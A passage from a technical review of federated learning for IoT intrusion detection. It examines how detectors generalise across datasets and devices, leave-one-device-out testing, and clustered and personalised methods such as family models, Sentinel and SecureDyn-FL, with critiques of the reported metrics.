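One cause is that the same kind of attack has different features on different networks. The decision tree that Hakim and colleagues trained relied most on whether a packet lacked a destination port. Packets without one made up 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The researchers had already replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to stop the models from memorising ports, but the models relied on the categories instead.

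*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a change of network. It uses two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which share features and attack types but come from different network environments. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, caught only 23.5% of attacks in the 2018 data after training on the 2017 data, although 99.6% of its alarms were real. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, it caught 29.5% of attacks, and only 25.6% of its alarms were real. A change of network can therefore cause missed attacks, false alarms or both.

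Normal traffic also differs between devices. Galal measured this effect by rebuilding Edge-IIoTset from its raw recordings and withholding one device's normal traffic at a time. The test set contained that traffic and 20% of the attack traffic, so the main change was in what counted as normal. The table shows balanced accuracy for two models trained on pooled data:

| Withheld device | Random forest | Neural network |
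|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture sensor | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| Water level sensor | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| pH sensor | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |
| Temperature and humidity sensor | 0.9118 | 0.9121 |
| Modbus device | 0.5083 | 0.8164 |

The random forest detector worked well on a fourth sensor after training on three similar ones, but not on a device that used Modbus, a protocol that industrial controllers use to operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Its macro F1 on the Modbus test was 0.31, which is what it would get by catching nearly all attacks but also flagging about 98% of normal traffic. It apparently learned to treat anything unlike a sensor report as an attack. Only one device used Modbus, so the result may not apply to other controllers.

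Datasets also differ in their labelling rules. Neto and colleagues labelled all traffic captured during an attack in CICIoT2023 as that attack, so a thermostat's routine temperature report sent during a flood would count as part of the flood. Labels in Gotham 2025 are based on the attack times, the attacker's address and known attack patterns, so the same report might be labelled normal. A detector that has learned one rule will then appear to make errors under the other. Merging attack types creates a similar problem. The Mirai traffic in CICIoT2023 consists of floods, while Mirai traffic in Gotham 2025 also includes scanning and password guessing, so a single "Mirai" class would cover different behaviour in each dataset.

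Finally, a detector can learn accidental features of one testbed. Galal found that the creators of Edge-IIoTset had processed normal and attack recordings separately. When a packet lacked a certain field, the software wrote "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attacks. Researchers who follow the dataset's instructions convert such text into categories, which turns the two spellings into different features. Any one of four columns is then enough to identify every attack, and five of six standard classifiers scored 100% this way. After Galal corrected the problem, macro F1 ranged from 70.0% to 95.0%. Traffic from another network would not contain this clue, so when a detector scores lower on a second dataset, part of the drop can come from an inflated score on the first. Bilal and colleagues used only numerical flow features, which should have avoided this artefact.

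### The left-out devices in N-BaIoT

An earlier study, *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021), found almost no problem with new devices. It used N-BaIoT, the dataset from the FedP3E experiment. The dataset covers nine devices, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat. The researchers trained the model on eight devices and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this with each device as the test device, running each test five times.

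They trained a supervised classifier on normal and attack traffic and an autoencoder on normal traffic alone. In the table, the classifier's data is half normal and half attack traffic, and the federated models averaged their parameters over 30 rounds:

| Detector and measure | Training | Known devices | New device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | Each device alone | 99.92% | 98.36% |
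| | Federated | 99.82% | 99.63% |
| | Centralised | 99.91% | 99.52% |
| Autoencoder, normal traffic passed | Each device alone | 97.38% | 59.66% |
| | Federated | 94.84% | 92.61% |
| | Centralised | 95.56% | 92.76% |

The federated classifier's participation gap, the difference in performance between known and new devices, was only 0.19 points. The federated autoencoder caught 99.98% of attacks on both groups, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2% on known devices and 7.4% on new ones. Autoencoders trained on a single device raised false alarms on 40% of a new device's normal traffic. These results are better evidence for the value of varied training data than Bilal and colleagues' combined test, because the test device took no part in training.

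But the task was much easier. The classifier only had to separate normal traffic from attacks, and all the attacks came from two botnet families, Mirai and Gafgyt. Seven of the nine devices had recordings of both, and the other two had only Gafgyt. So whichever device was left out, the others had recordings of the same attack families, usually on several kinds of hardware. All the recordings came from one dataset with the same 115 features, and the clients shared one feature scale.

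Rey and colleagues also gave every device the same number of samples and the same proportion of attacks, by duplicating some samples and discarding others. In the original data, normal traffic makes up 1.6% of the thermostat's samples and 16% of the baby monitor's. Equalising the devices removed quantity skew and differences in attack prevalence, leaving mainly feature shift between devices in the same lab.

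The averages over nine test devices could also hide a failure on one of them. The classifier's average accuracy of 99.63% means that no device's mean accuracy was below 96.7%. But the autoencoder passed an average of 92.61% of normal traffic, so it could have passed as little as 33% on one device if it passed all of it on the other eight.

### Testing on an absent device or site

If researchers divide a dataset randomly among clients, every client gets traffic from the same devices, and often from the same attack bursts. A high score then means that the detector can classify more of the same traffic. Bilal and colleagues' TII-SSRC-23 scores come from this kind of random split.

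Dividing the data by device does not test a detector on unseen devices if every device takes part in training. In a federated experiment, Galal gave each of the five Edge-IIoTset devices its own client and found that macro F1 was only 0.0037 lower than with an even division. Galal concludes that differences between clients matter less than communication overhead, but notes that the test data came from a random split. The pooled random forest's balanced accuracy fell by 49 points when Modbus traffic was absent from training, but the federated experiment did not include a test with an absent device.

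A proper test trains on all clients except one, tests on that client and repeats this for each client. *FedFA* (2023) does this outside intrusion detection and still finds a significant participation gap. Data from the absent device must also not be used to choose the feature scale, model settings or alarm threshold. Rey and colleagues followed this rule. They also split each recording by time and discarded a small part between the training and test data, because packets recorded close together have similar features. To complete the test, they would have needed to report each device's score rather than the average.

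The comparison with a centralised baseline still applies if the baseline also trains without the absent device. It would also help to test new normal traffic with familiar attacks, then familiar normal traffic with new attacks, and finally new normal traffic with new attacks. Leaving out a whole site takes more preparation because both sites' recordings need the same feature extraction and labelling rules. Otherwise, the test measures differences in processing as well as in traffic.

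Testing a detector on devices absent from training requires data that identify each device. Belarbi, Spyridopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Gotham Dataset 2025*, recorded 78 emulated IoT devices separately, at the connection between each device and its gateway. The devices use several protocols and belong to four network segments, so researchers can leave out one device, every device of a type or an entire segment. Leaving out one of the 15 identical cooler motors tests very little. Leaving out all the street and museum cameras is a harder test because it would remove most of the video traffic from training. One segment has only normal traffic, so researchers can use it only to measure false alarms. Leaving out a segment imitates a new site, but all four segments belong to the same emulated testbed, so researchers still need to test on a second, independently built network.

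The dataset's own federated example does not report results for absent devices. After ten rounds with 13 devices each, the global model reached 89% accuracy, but its F1 was 0 on the infection stage of attacks and it correctly classified only 52% of normal traffic. If the server drew 13 of the 78 devices at random in each round, about 13 devices would never have trained. Scoring these devices separately would have been a simple test of the participation gap. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026) also uses Gotham, but only with pooled training.

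A test with an absent device can also measure how many local labels the detector needs to recover. Hakim and colleagues added labelled Gotham packets to their Edge-IIoTset models. With 14,805 packets, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but smaller samples did not help. An LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 packets but only 0.429 with 14,805, and a small convolutional network did not improve. They retrained the decision tree on the old and new data together but continued training the neural networks on the new data alone, so the comparison does not show which type of model adapts best.

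## Separate models for device groups and single devices

Most of the remedies so far try to make one global model work for every client, but clients can also use different models. In the earlier example of client drift, client A had its lowest error at w = 0 and client B at w = 1, so the best shared value, 0.9, was not ideal for either. With separate models, both clients would have zero error. **Clustered federated learning** trains one model for each group of similar clients. **Personalised** methods, such as Fed+, give each client its own model, which still learns from the other clients. Studies of both approaches report large gains on skewed data, but they usually test each model only on the kinds of traffic its clients already have.

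### Grouping clients by device, traffic or hardware

In federated intrusion detection, using one model per device type goes back to DÏoT (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which Izadi and Ahmadi describe as one of the first federated detectors. Gateways train recurrent neural networks on their devices' traffic, and a central service merges the networks. The networks learn what is normal for a type of device, so a camera's traffic is useful for training even if it contains no attacks.

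Later methods group clients by how they learn. *Hybrid clustering-guided federated learning for robust intrusion detection* (García-Sáez, Ruiz-Villafranca and colleagues, 2026) describes two foundational ones. In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, each client joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss on its own data. Clustered Federated Learning, which shares its name with the field, repeatedly splits clients into two groups by the directions of their gradients. It would separate A and B because their gradients point in opposite directions at any w between 0 and 1.

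Izadi and Ahmadi's own method, CF-HFC, groups devices by hardware and lets a device belong partly to several groups. The cloud then merges the group models into one and sends it to every device. The method reduces the time spent waiting for slow devices, but no group keeps a model suited to its own traffic.

### Forming families of clients

García-Sáez and colleagues train one model per "family" of clients and a global model as a fallback. Each round has six steps:

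1. Each client makes three passes through its data. It then sorts its samples into a few groups with K-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of several centres. In the first round it compares the samples' features, and in later rounds the class probabilities that its model gives them.
2. The client sends the server its model and a signature, which lists each group's share of the samples, centre and spread.
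3. The server pools the groups from all clients and clusters them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that can handle regions of different density. Each dense region defines a family, and isolated points count as noise.
4. A client joins the family that contains most of its groups. However, it stays in its previous family if at least a share τ of its groups still belong there.
5. The server averages the models in each family by sample count and blends the result with the family's previous model. It also averages all clients' models into the fallback.
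6. Each client receives its family's model, or the fallback if all its groups are noise.

Suppose a client has four groups, and only one still belongs to its old family. The share is 0.25, so the client stays if τ is 0.1 and moves if τ is 0.5. García-Sáez and colleagues write at one point that a larger τ makes membership more stable, but under their rule and in their results, a larger τ makes it less stable.

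The previous family model starts with a weight of 0.3 in the blend. The weight shrinks by 5% per round to a minimum of 0.1, so it is still 0.19 in round ten, the last round of the experiments. The blending slows changes in a family's model when its members change.

Family membership was least stable where the clients differed most. In tests with 15 clients on Edge-IIoTset, clients stayed in a family for 8.3 rounds on average when they had nearly the same class mix and τ was 0.1. Under strong skew (a Dirichlet α of 0.1), they stayed for only 2.2 to 2.6 rounds, depending on τ, and none kept the same family throughout. Some of this movement may be an artefact, because HDBSCAN renumbers its clusters each time and the printed algorithm has no step for matching new families to old ones. But the consistency of a client's companions, which does not depend on the numbering, was also only 28% to 34%.

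### Clients that fit no family

A client with unusual traffic gets the fallback model, which is essentially what FedAvg would give it. Clients are again weighted by sample count, so a small client with a unique attack, like the WebDDoS client in Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' benchmark, would have almost no influence on the model. The fallback could even be worse than FedAvg, because clients start each round from different family models, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging works better when models share a starting point.

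García-Sáez and colleagues argue that this arrangement keeps outliers from contaminating the family models, but they report no separate score for clients on the fallback. Under strong skew, only 2% to 3.3% of clients were outliers on average, or at most half a client per round, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. New clients also start on the fallback. DÏoT has an advantage here because a gateway that recognises a new device as a camera can give it the camera model immediately.

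### Scores after ten rounds

The table shows weighted F1 under strong skew. Each cell lists the score for the family models, then the best score among FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedAdam, which adapts the server's updates to each parameter.

| Detector | Edge-IIoTset | RT-IoT22 | X-IIoTID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.912 / 0.855 | 0.970 / 0.909 | 0.939 / 0.890 |
| Support vector machine | 0.913 / 0.878 | 0.985 / 0.952 | 0.957 / 0.919 |
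| Fully connected network | 0.824 / 0.681 | 0.978 / 0.665 | 0.954 / 0.549 |
| Convolutional network | 0.878 / 0.843 | 0.948 / 0.887 | 0.891 / 0.826 |

The family models score highest in every comparison, usually by three to seven points. García-Sáez and colleagues give the largest gain as 19.9% in their abstract and 12% in their introduction. Neither figure matches the final results, where the fully connected network beats FedAvg by 55 points on X-IIoTID.

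That 55-point gap probably comes more from the weak baseline than from the families. FedAvg's accuracy with this network was 44.7%, and labelling everything normal would have been more accurate, since 51.4% of the dataset is normal traffic. With logistic regression, a much simpler model, FedAvg reached an F1 of 0.873 on the same data.

The comparison also depends on the round. With the convolutional network on Edge-IIoTset, FedAvg had an F1 of 0.961 after round 8, compared with 0.910 for the family models. After round 10, FedAvg had dropped to 0.730 and the family models to 0.878. If the server had saved the model that scored best on a validation set, as Sun and colleagues' server did, FedAvg might have scored higher than the family models. The results include no repeated runs or comparisons with other clustered or personalised methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the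 grouping itself. The blending in step 5 might also make the last round more reliable.

Weighted F1 can also hide missed attacks. The four rarest attack types in X-IIoTID, including ransomware, make up 1.1% of the samples. A family model could miss all of them and still score close to 0.99.

### A private teacher and a shared student

*Sentinel* (October 2025) gives every client its own detector. Each client has two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays on the client and makes the final decisions. The client sends the student to the server, which combines it with the other clients' students. In the main version, the teacher has 20,741 parameters and the student has 7,813.

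The two networks learn from each other through distillation. Before computing their output probabilities, Sentinel divides the scores by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, if two classes have scores of 4 and 1, the first has a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 3. The distillation loss is:

L_KD = w̄ T² × [(1 − γ) D(p_S ‖ p_T) + δ D(p_T ‖ p_S)]

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. γ is the share of samples on which the two networks predict the same class, δ is their joint confidence, and w̄ is the average class weight in the batch. The first term transfers knowledge from teacher to student and counts most when they disagree. The second transfers knowledge from student to teacher and counts most when both are confident. If they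 agree on 90% of samples with a joint confidence of 0.95, the terms' weights are 0.1 and 0.95, so knowledge passes mainly from student to teacher. A further loss aligns the networks' internal features.

### Balancing classes and clients

To keep common traffic from dominating local training, Sentinel gives class c the weight:

w_c = (1 − β) / (1 − β^n_c), with β = 0.999

Here n_c is the number of samples the client has of the class. The weight is about 0.1 for a class with 10 samples, 0.0016 for one with 1,000 and 0.001 for one with 100,000. Very rare classes therefore get much more weight than common ones, whose weights differ little from each other.

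According to the paper, the software then limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5 and rescales them to an average of 1. That order would remove almost all of the balancing, because every class with six or more samples has a weight below 0.2 and would be raised to 0.2. The code probably rescales first, which would give the three classes above weights of 2.9, 0.2 and 0.2. In either order, weighting can't help with an attack for which the client has no samples.

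At the server, Sentinel gives every client equal influence:

g_i = w_global − w_i

ḡ = (1/N) Σ g_i / ‖g_i‖

v ← 0.9v + 0.1ḡ

w_global ← w_global − v

Here w_i is client i's student model after local training, and N is the number of clients. Dividing the update g_i by its length ‖g_i‖ leaves only its direction, so a client whose model moved 100 times as far as another's has no more influence. The vector v averages the current direction with earlier ones to reduce swings between rounds.

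This removes both advantages that large clients had in the DDoS benchmark, their sample weight and their longer local training. However, a client with almost nothing left to learn also sends a full-length update. If its small change was mostly noise, the server amplifies that noise.

### Results on IoTID20 and 5GNIDD

The experiments used ten clients, 100 rounds and two public datasets, IoTID20 from IoT devices and 5GNIDD from a 5G network. The table shows averages over clients under strong skew. Per-FedAvg trains a starting model that each client adapts. FedRep shares the feature layers but keeps each client's classifier private. APPLE lets each client learn how much to use the other clients' models.

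| Method | IoTID20 accuracy | IoTID20 macro F1 | 5GNIDD accuracy | 5GNIDD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 31.01% | 13.07% | 41.71% | 16.57% |
| FedProx | 55.93% | 31.36% | 75.44% | 41.56% |
| SCAFFOLD | 31.09% | 11.48% | 99.85% | 88.78% |
| Per-FedAvg | 94.18% | 58.51% | 99.78% | 76.69% |
| FedRep | 93.01% | 61.29% | 99.10% | 71.07% |
| APPLE | 91.19% | 54.75% | 99.88% | 88.90% |
| Sentinel | 96.00% | 78.13% | 99.96% | 97.29% |

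Sentinel has the best macro F1 on both datasets. But SCAFFOLD, which trains a single global model, does almost as well as the best personalised baseline on 5GNIDD, so strong skew does not always require personalisation. Ditto, another personalised method, has the same figures as FedAvg on IoTID20. It trains a global model alongside its personalised ones, and the researchers may have scored the global model by mistake.

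The paper does not report the worst client's score, but the mean and standard deviation limit what it can be. On IoTID20, Sentinel's accuracy across the ten clients has a mean of 96% and a standard deviation of 9.24 points. Since no client can exceed 100%, the worst client must be between 68% and 77%. By the same reasoning, FedAvg's worst client is at 11% or below. Sentinel appears to help the weakest clients a great deal, but it still misclassifies about a quarter or more of the traffic on at least one client.

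Macro F1 on local data can also be higher for models that detect fewer types of attack. Common software averages F1 over every class that appears in the labels or the predictions. Suppose a client has thousands of flows in two classes, and a detector gets all of them right except one, which it assigns to a third class. That third class has an F1 of 0, so macro F1 falls from 100% to about 67%. A personalised detector that never predicts absent classes avoids this penalty. If the Sentinel experiments averaged F1 this way, it would partly explain Per-FedAvg's low macro F1 on 5GNIDD.

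### What the ablations leave out

The researchers removed components from the version in which teacher and student have the same architecture. These are the macro F1 scores on IoTID20:

| Components | Strong skew | Similar clients |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 69.72% | 92.22% |
| Distillation and feature alignment | 71.19% | 91.91% |
| Distillation and class-balanced loss | 71.98% | 92.01% |
| All three | 77.92% | 92.42% |

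Under strong skew, alignment and class balancing each add one to two points alone, and together they add eight. They make almost no difference when clients are similar. All the experiments used one random seed, so the size of the gain could differ in another run.

Every configuration includes distillation and the same server aggregation, so the table does not show what either contributes. The most useful missing baseline is the teacher trained alone with the class-balanced loss, which would show how much the teachers gain from other clients. In Mármol Campos and colleagues' study, clients did nearly as well training alone as with Fed+, and the same might be true of Sentinel's teachers.

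### Distillation from the global model

Peng, Wu and Xiao (2025), in *FD-IDS*, use distillation to protect a single global model. As in Aljahdali and colleagues' method, the previous global model acts as a teacher during local training, alongside the correct labels:

loss = 0.5 × label loss + 0.5 × distillation loss + 0.1 × FedProx penalty

With nine clients and strong skew, adding distillation to FedProx raised accuracy from 91.89% to 93.86% on Edge-IIoTset and from 81.51% to 83.81% on N-BaIoT. With mild skew, distillation added less than 0.2 points on either dataset.

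Peng and colleagues also report the accuracy of individual clients' models after local training. On Edge-IIoTset, the worst client's model scored 7.32% after the first round and 88.25% after the fortieth, compared with 93.86% for the global model. They divided only the training data among the clients, so these scores appear to come from one test set containing all the attacks. If so, the overall accuracy of a model trained on one client's skewed data was only about six points below the global model's. That model could still miss a rare attack with little effect on its accuracy. The paper reports no worst-client scores without distillation, so it is unclear whether distillation prevented a larger drop.

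### Local fit and attacks not yet seen

García-Sáez et al. and Sentinel both split each client's data into training and test sets, so a client's test contains only attacks it has already recorded. Under strong skew in García-Sáez et al.'s experiments, more than half of the clients lack at least one class. A detector on one of these clients could become unable to recognise the missing class without any change in its test score.

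The results show signs of this easier test. With logistic regression on RT-IoT22, the family models' F1 rose from 0.917 to 0.970 as the skew increased, compared with 0.924 for the centralised model. García-Sáez and colleagues attribute such gains over centralised training to specialisation, but a model also has fewer classes to confuse when its client has fewer of them. In the Sentinel experiments, FedRep's accuracy on IoTID20 rose from 91.69% with similar clients to 93.01% under strong skew.

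Grouping similar clients can make the problem worse. In Mármol Campos and colleagues' division of TON_IoT by address, clients 1, 3 and 7 have almost only benign traffic. A clustering method would probably put them in one group, whose model would train on more than a million benign flows and four attacks. That model could score nearly 100% on all three clients by never raising an alarm. It would probably miss a cross-site scripting attack on client 7, even though seven other clients had recorded many examples of that attack.

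Sentinel's student contains some knowledge from other clients, but the teacher learns from the student's outputs only on local traffic. If a client has no backdoor flows, the teacher can learn at most which local flows look slightly like a backdoor. Local training also lowers the scores of absent classes, as in Datta and Imtiaz's experiment, and this affects both networks.

Riyadi and Dewi's local models give an idea of the possible loss. They averaged about 34% accuracy, probably on a pooled test set, but they are an extreme case because they had no help from other clients. Peng and colleagues' six-point loss is much smaller, but their clients restart from the global model in every round, while Sentinel's teachers never do.

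A fair test would combine a client's own normal traffic with every attack in the federation and report recall separately for attacks the client has recorded and those it has not. Researchers can do this easily because they hold all the data. Another test, which the Sentinel paper attributes to Popoola and colleagues (2022), removes one attack class from each client's training data to imitate a new attack.

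Clients could also keep the global model as a second detector and raise an alarm when either model flags traffic. If the personalised model flags 0.5% of normal traffic and the global model flags 1%, the combination flags at most 1.5%. Sentinel's clients already receive the shared student in every round, so this would need no extra communication. They would have to use the student as received from the server, before local training weakens its ability to detect attacks absent from their own data.

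### Clients with no attack samples

Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, tested a federation in which half of the clients had no attack samples. They divided a reduced version of N-BaIoT among 20 clients, ten with 500 normal samples each and ten with 1,000 attack samples each. Their system mainly defends against malicious clients, but they also ran it without any. Accuracy was 98.40% and F1 was 0.9838.

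The central test set contained both normal traffic and attacks, so a detector could not score well by always choosing one class. It probably held about 27,000 normal and 24,000 attack samples. An accuracy of 98.40% means about 816 errors, so the model missed at most about 3.4% of attacks and flagged at most about 3% of normal traffic. A client that has never seen an attack could therefore get useful protection from the other clients, at least against these attack types.

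This result is evidence for the global model, not for personalisation. Each client has a shared feature extractor, a global classifier and a private classifier, but Soomro and colleagues tested the aggregated model. The private classifier trains with a logit-adjusted loss, −log p_y, where y is the true class and:

p_c = a_c^τ exp(s_c) / Σ_j a_j^τ exp(s_j)

Here s_c is the score for class c, a_c is that class's share of the batch, and τ controls the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment prevents common classes from dominating the classifier. But at a client with only normal traffic, a is 1 for normal and 0 for attacks, so the probability of "normal" is 1 whatever the scores are, and the loss is 0. The same happens at the clients with only attacks. If the code follows this formula, the private classifiers learned nothing in this experiment.

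The global classifier succeeded here, but in Darwish and colleagues' experiment on N-BaIoT, FedAvg reached only 49.39% when each of three clients had one class. Short local training may explain part of the difference, because Soomro and colleagues' clients take only 32 or 64 small steps per round. It may also help explain the results in Islam and colleagues' larger federations.

The results without malicious clients do not establish that SecureDyn-FL beats FedAvg on skewed data either. In a second such experiment, which used a Dirichlet split, SecureDyn-FL has the highest accuracy according to the text, at 98.42%, but the table lists 97.42% for it and 98.04% for FedAvg. The researchers also divided the samples by label rather than by device, so they did not test whether the model raises false alarms on a particular device's normal traffic.

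### Labels, computing and small groups

García-Sáez and colleagues' family models and Sentinel's teachers both learn from labelled traffic, and each client needs its own labels. In García-Sáez and colleagues' experiments, a client could have as few as 100 samples, which leaves 20 for testing. One error then changes its accuracy by five points, so an operator could not reliably tell whether the family model or the fallback was better for that client.

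Grouping clients adds little overhead. The signatures add 1.3% to what a client uploads, while SCAFFOLD's control variates double it. Total running time ranged from 15% shorter to 13% longer than with the single-model methods. Sentinel needs more computation because every client trains two networks. A round on IoTID20 took 325 seconds, compared with 76 for FedAvg, and a version with convolutional networks took 550. Sending only the student uses less bandwidth than sending the teacher, but the student is the same size as the model that FedAvg sends. The Sentinel researchers expect gateways or nearby edge servers to do the training, since a small sensor could hardly run it.

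Small groups weaken the case for federation. When the data were strongly skewed, García-Sáez and colleagues' 15 clients formed five or six groups of about three clients each. A group that small may have few examples of a rare attack, and one malicious member could supply a third or more of its model.

Small groups also offer less privacy. The signatures alone reveal a lot, because a group centre expressed as class probabilities shows roughly what share of a client's traffic its model labels as a given attack. García-Sáez and colleagues argue that blending in the previous family model hides individual contributions even when a family shrinks to one client. But the previous model is weighted at only 0.1 to 0.3, so 70% to 90% of the new family model would come from that client. In a family of two, a client that knows the weights and the previous family model could subtract its own share and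 recover the other client's parameters.
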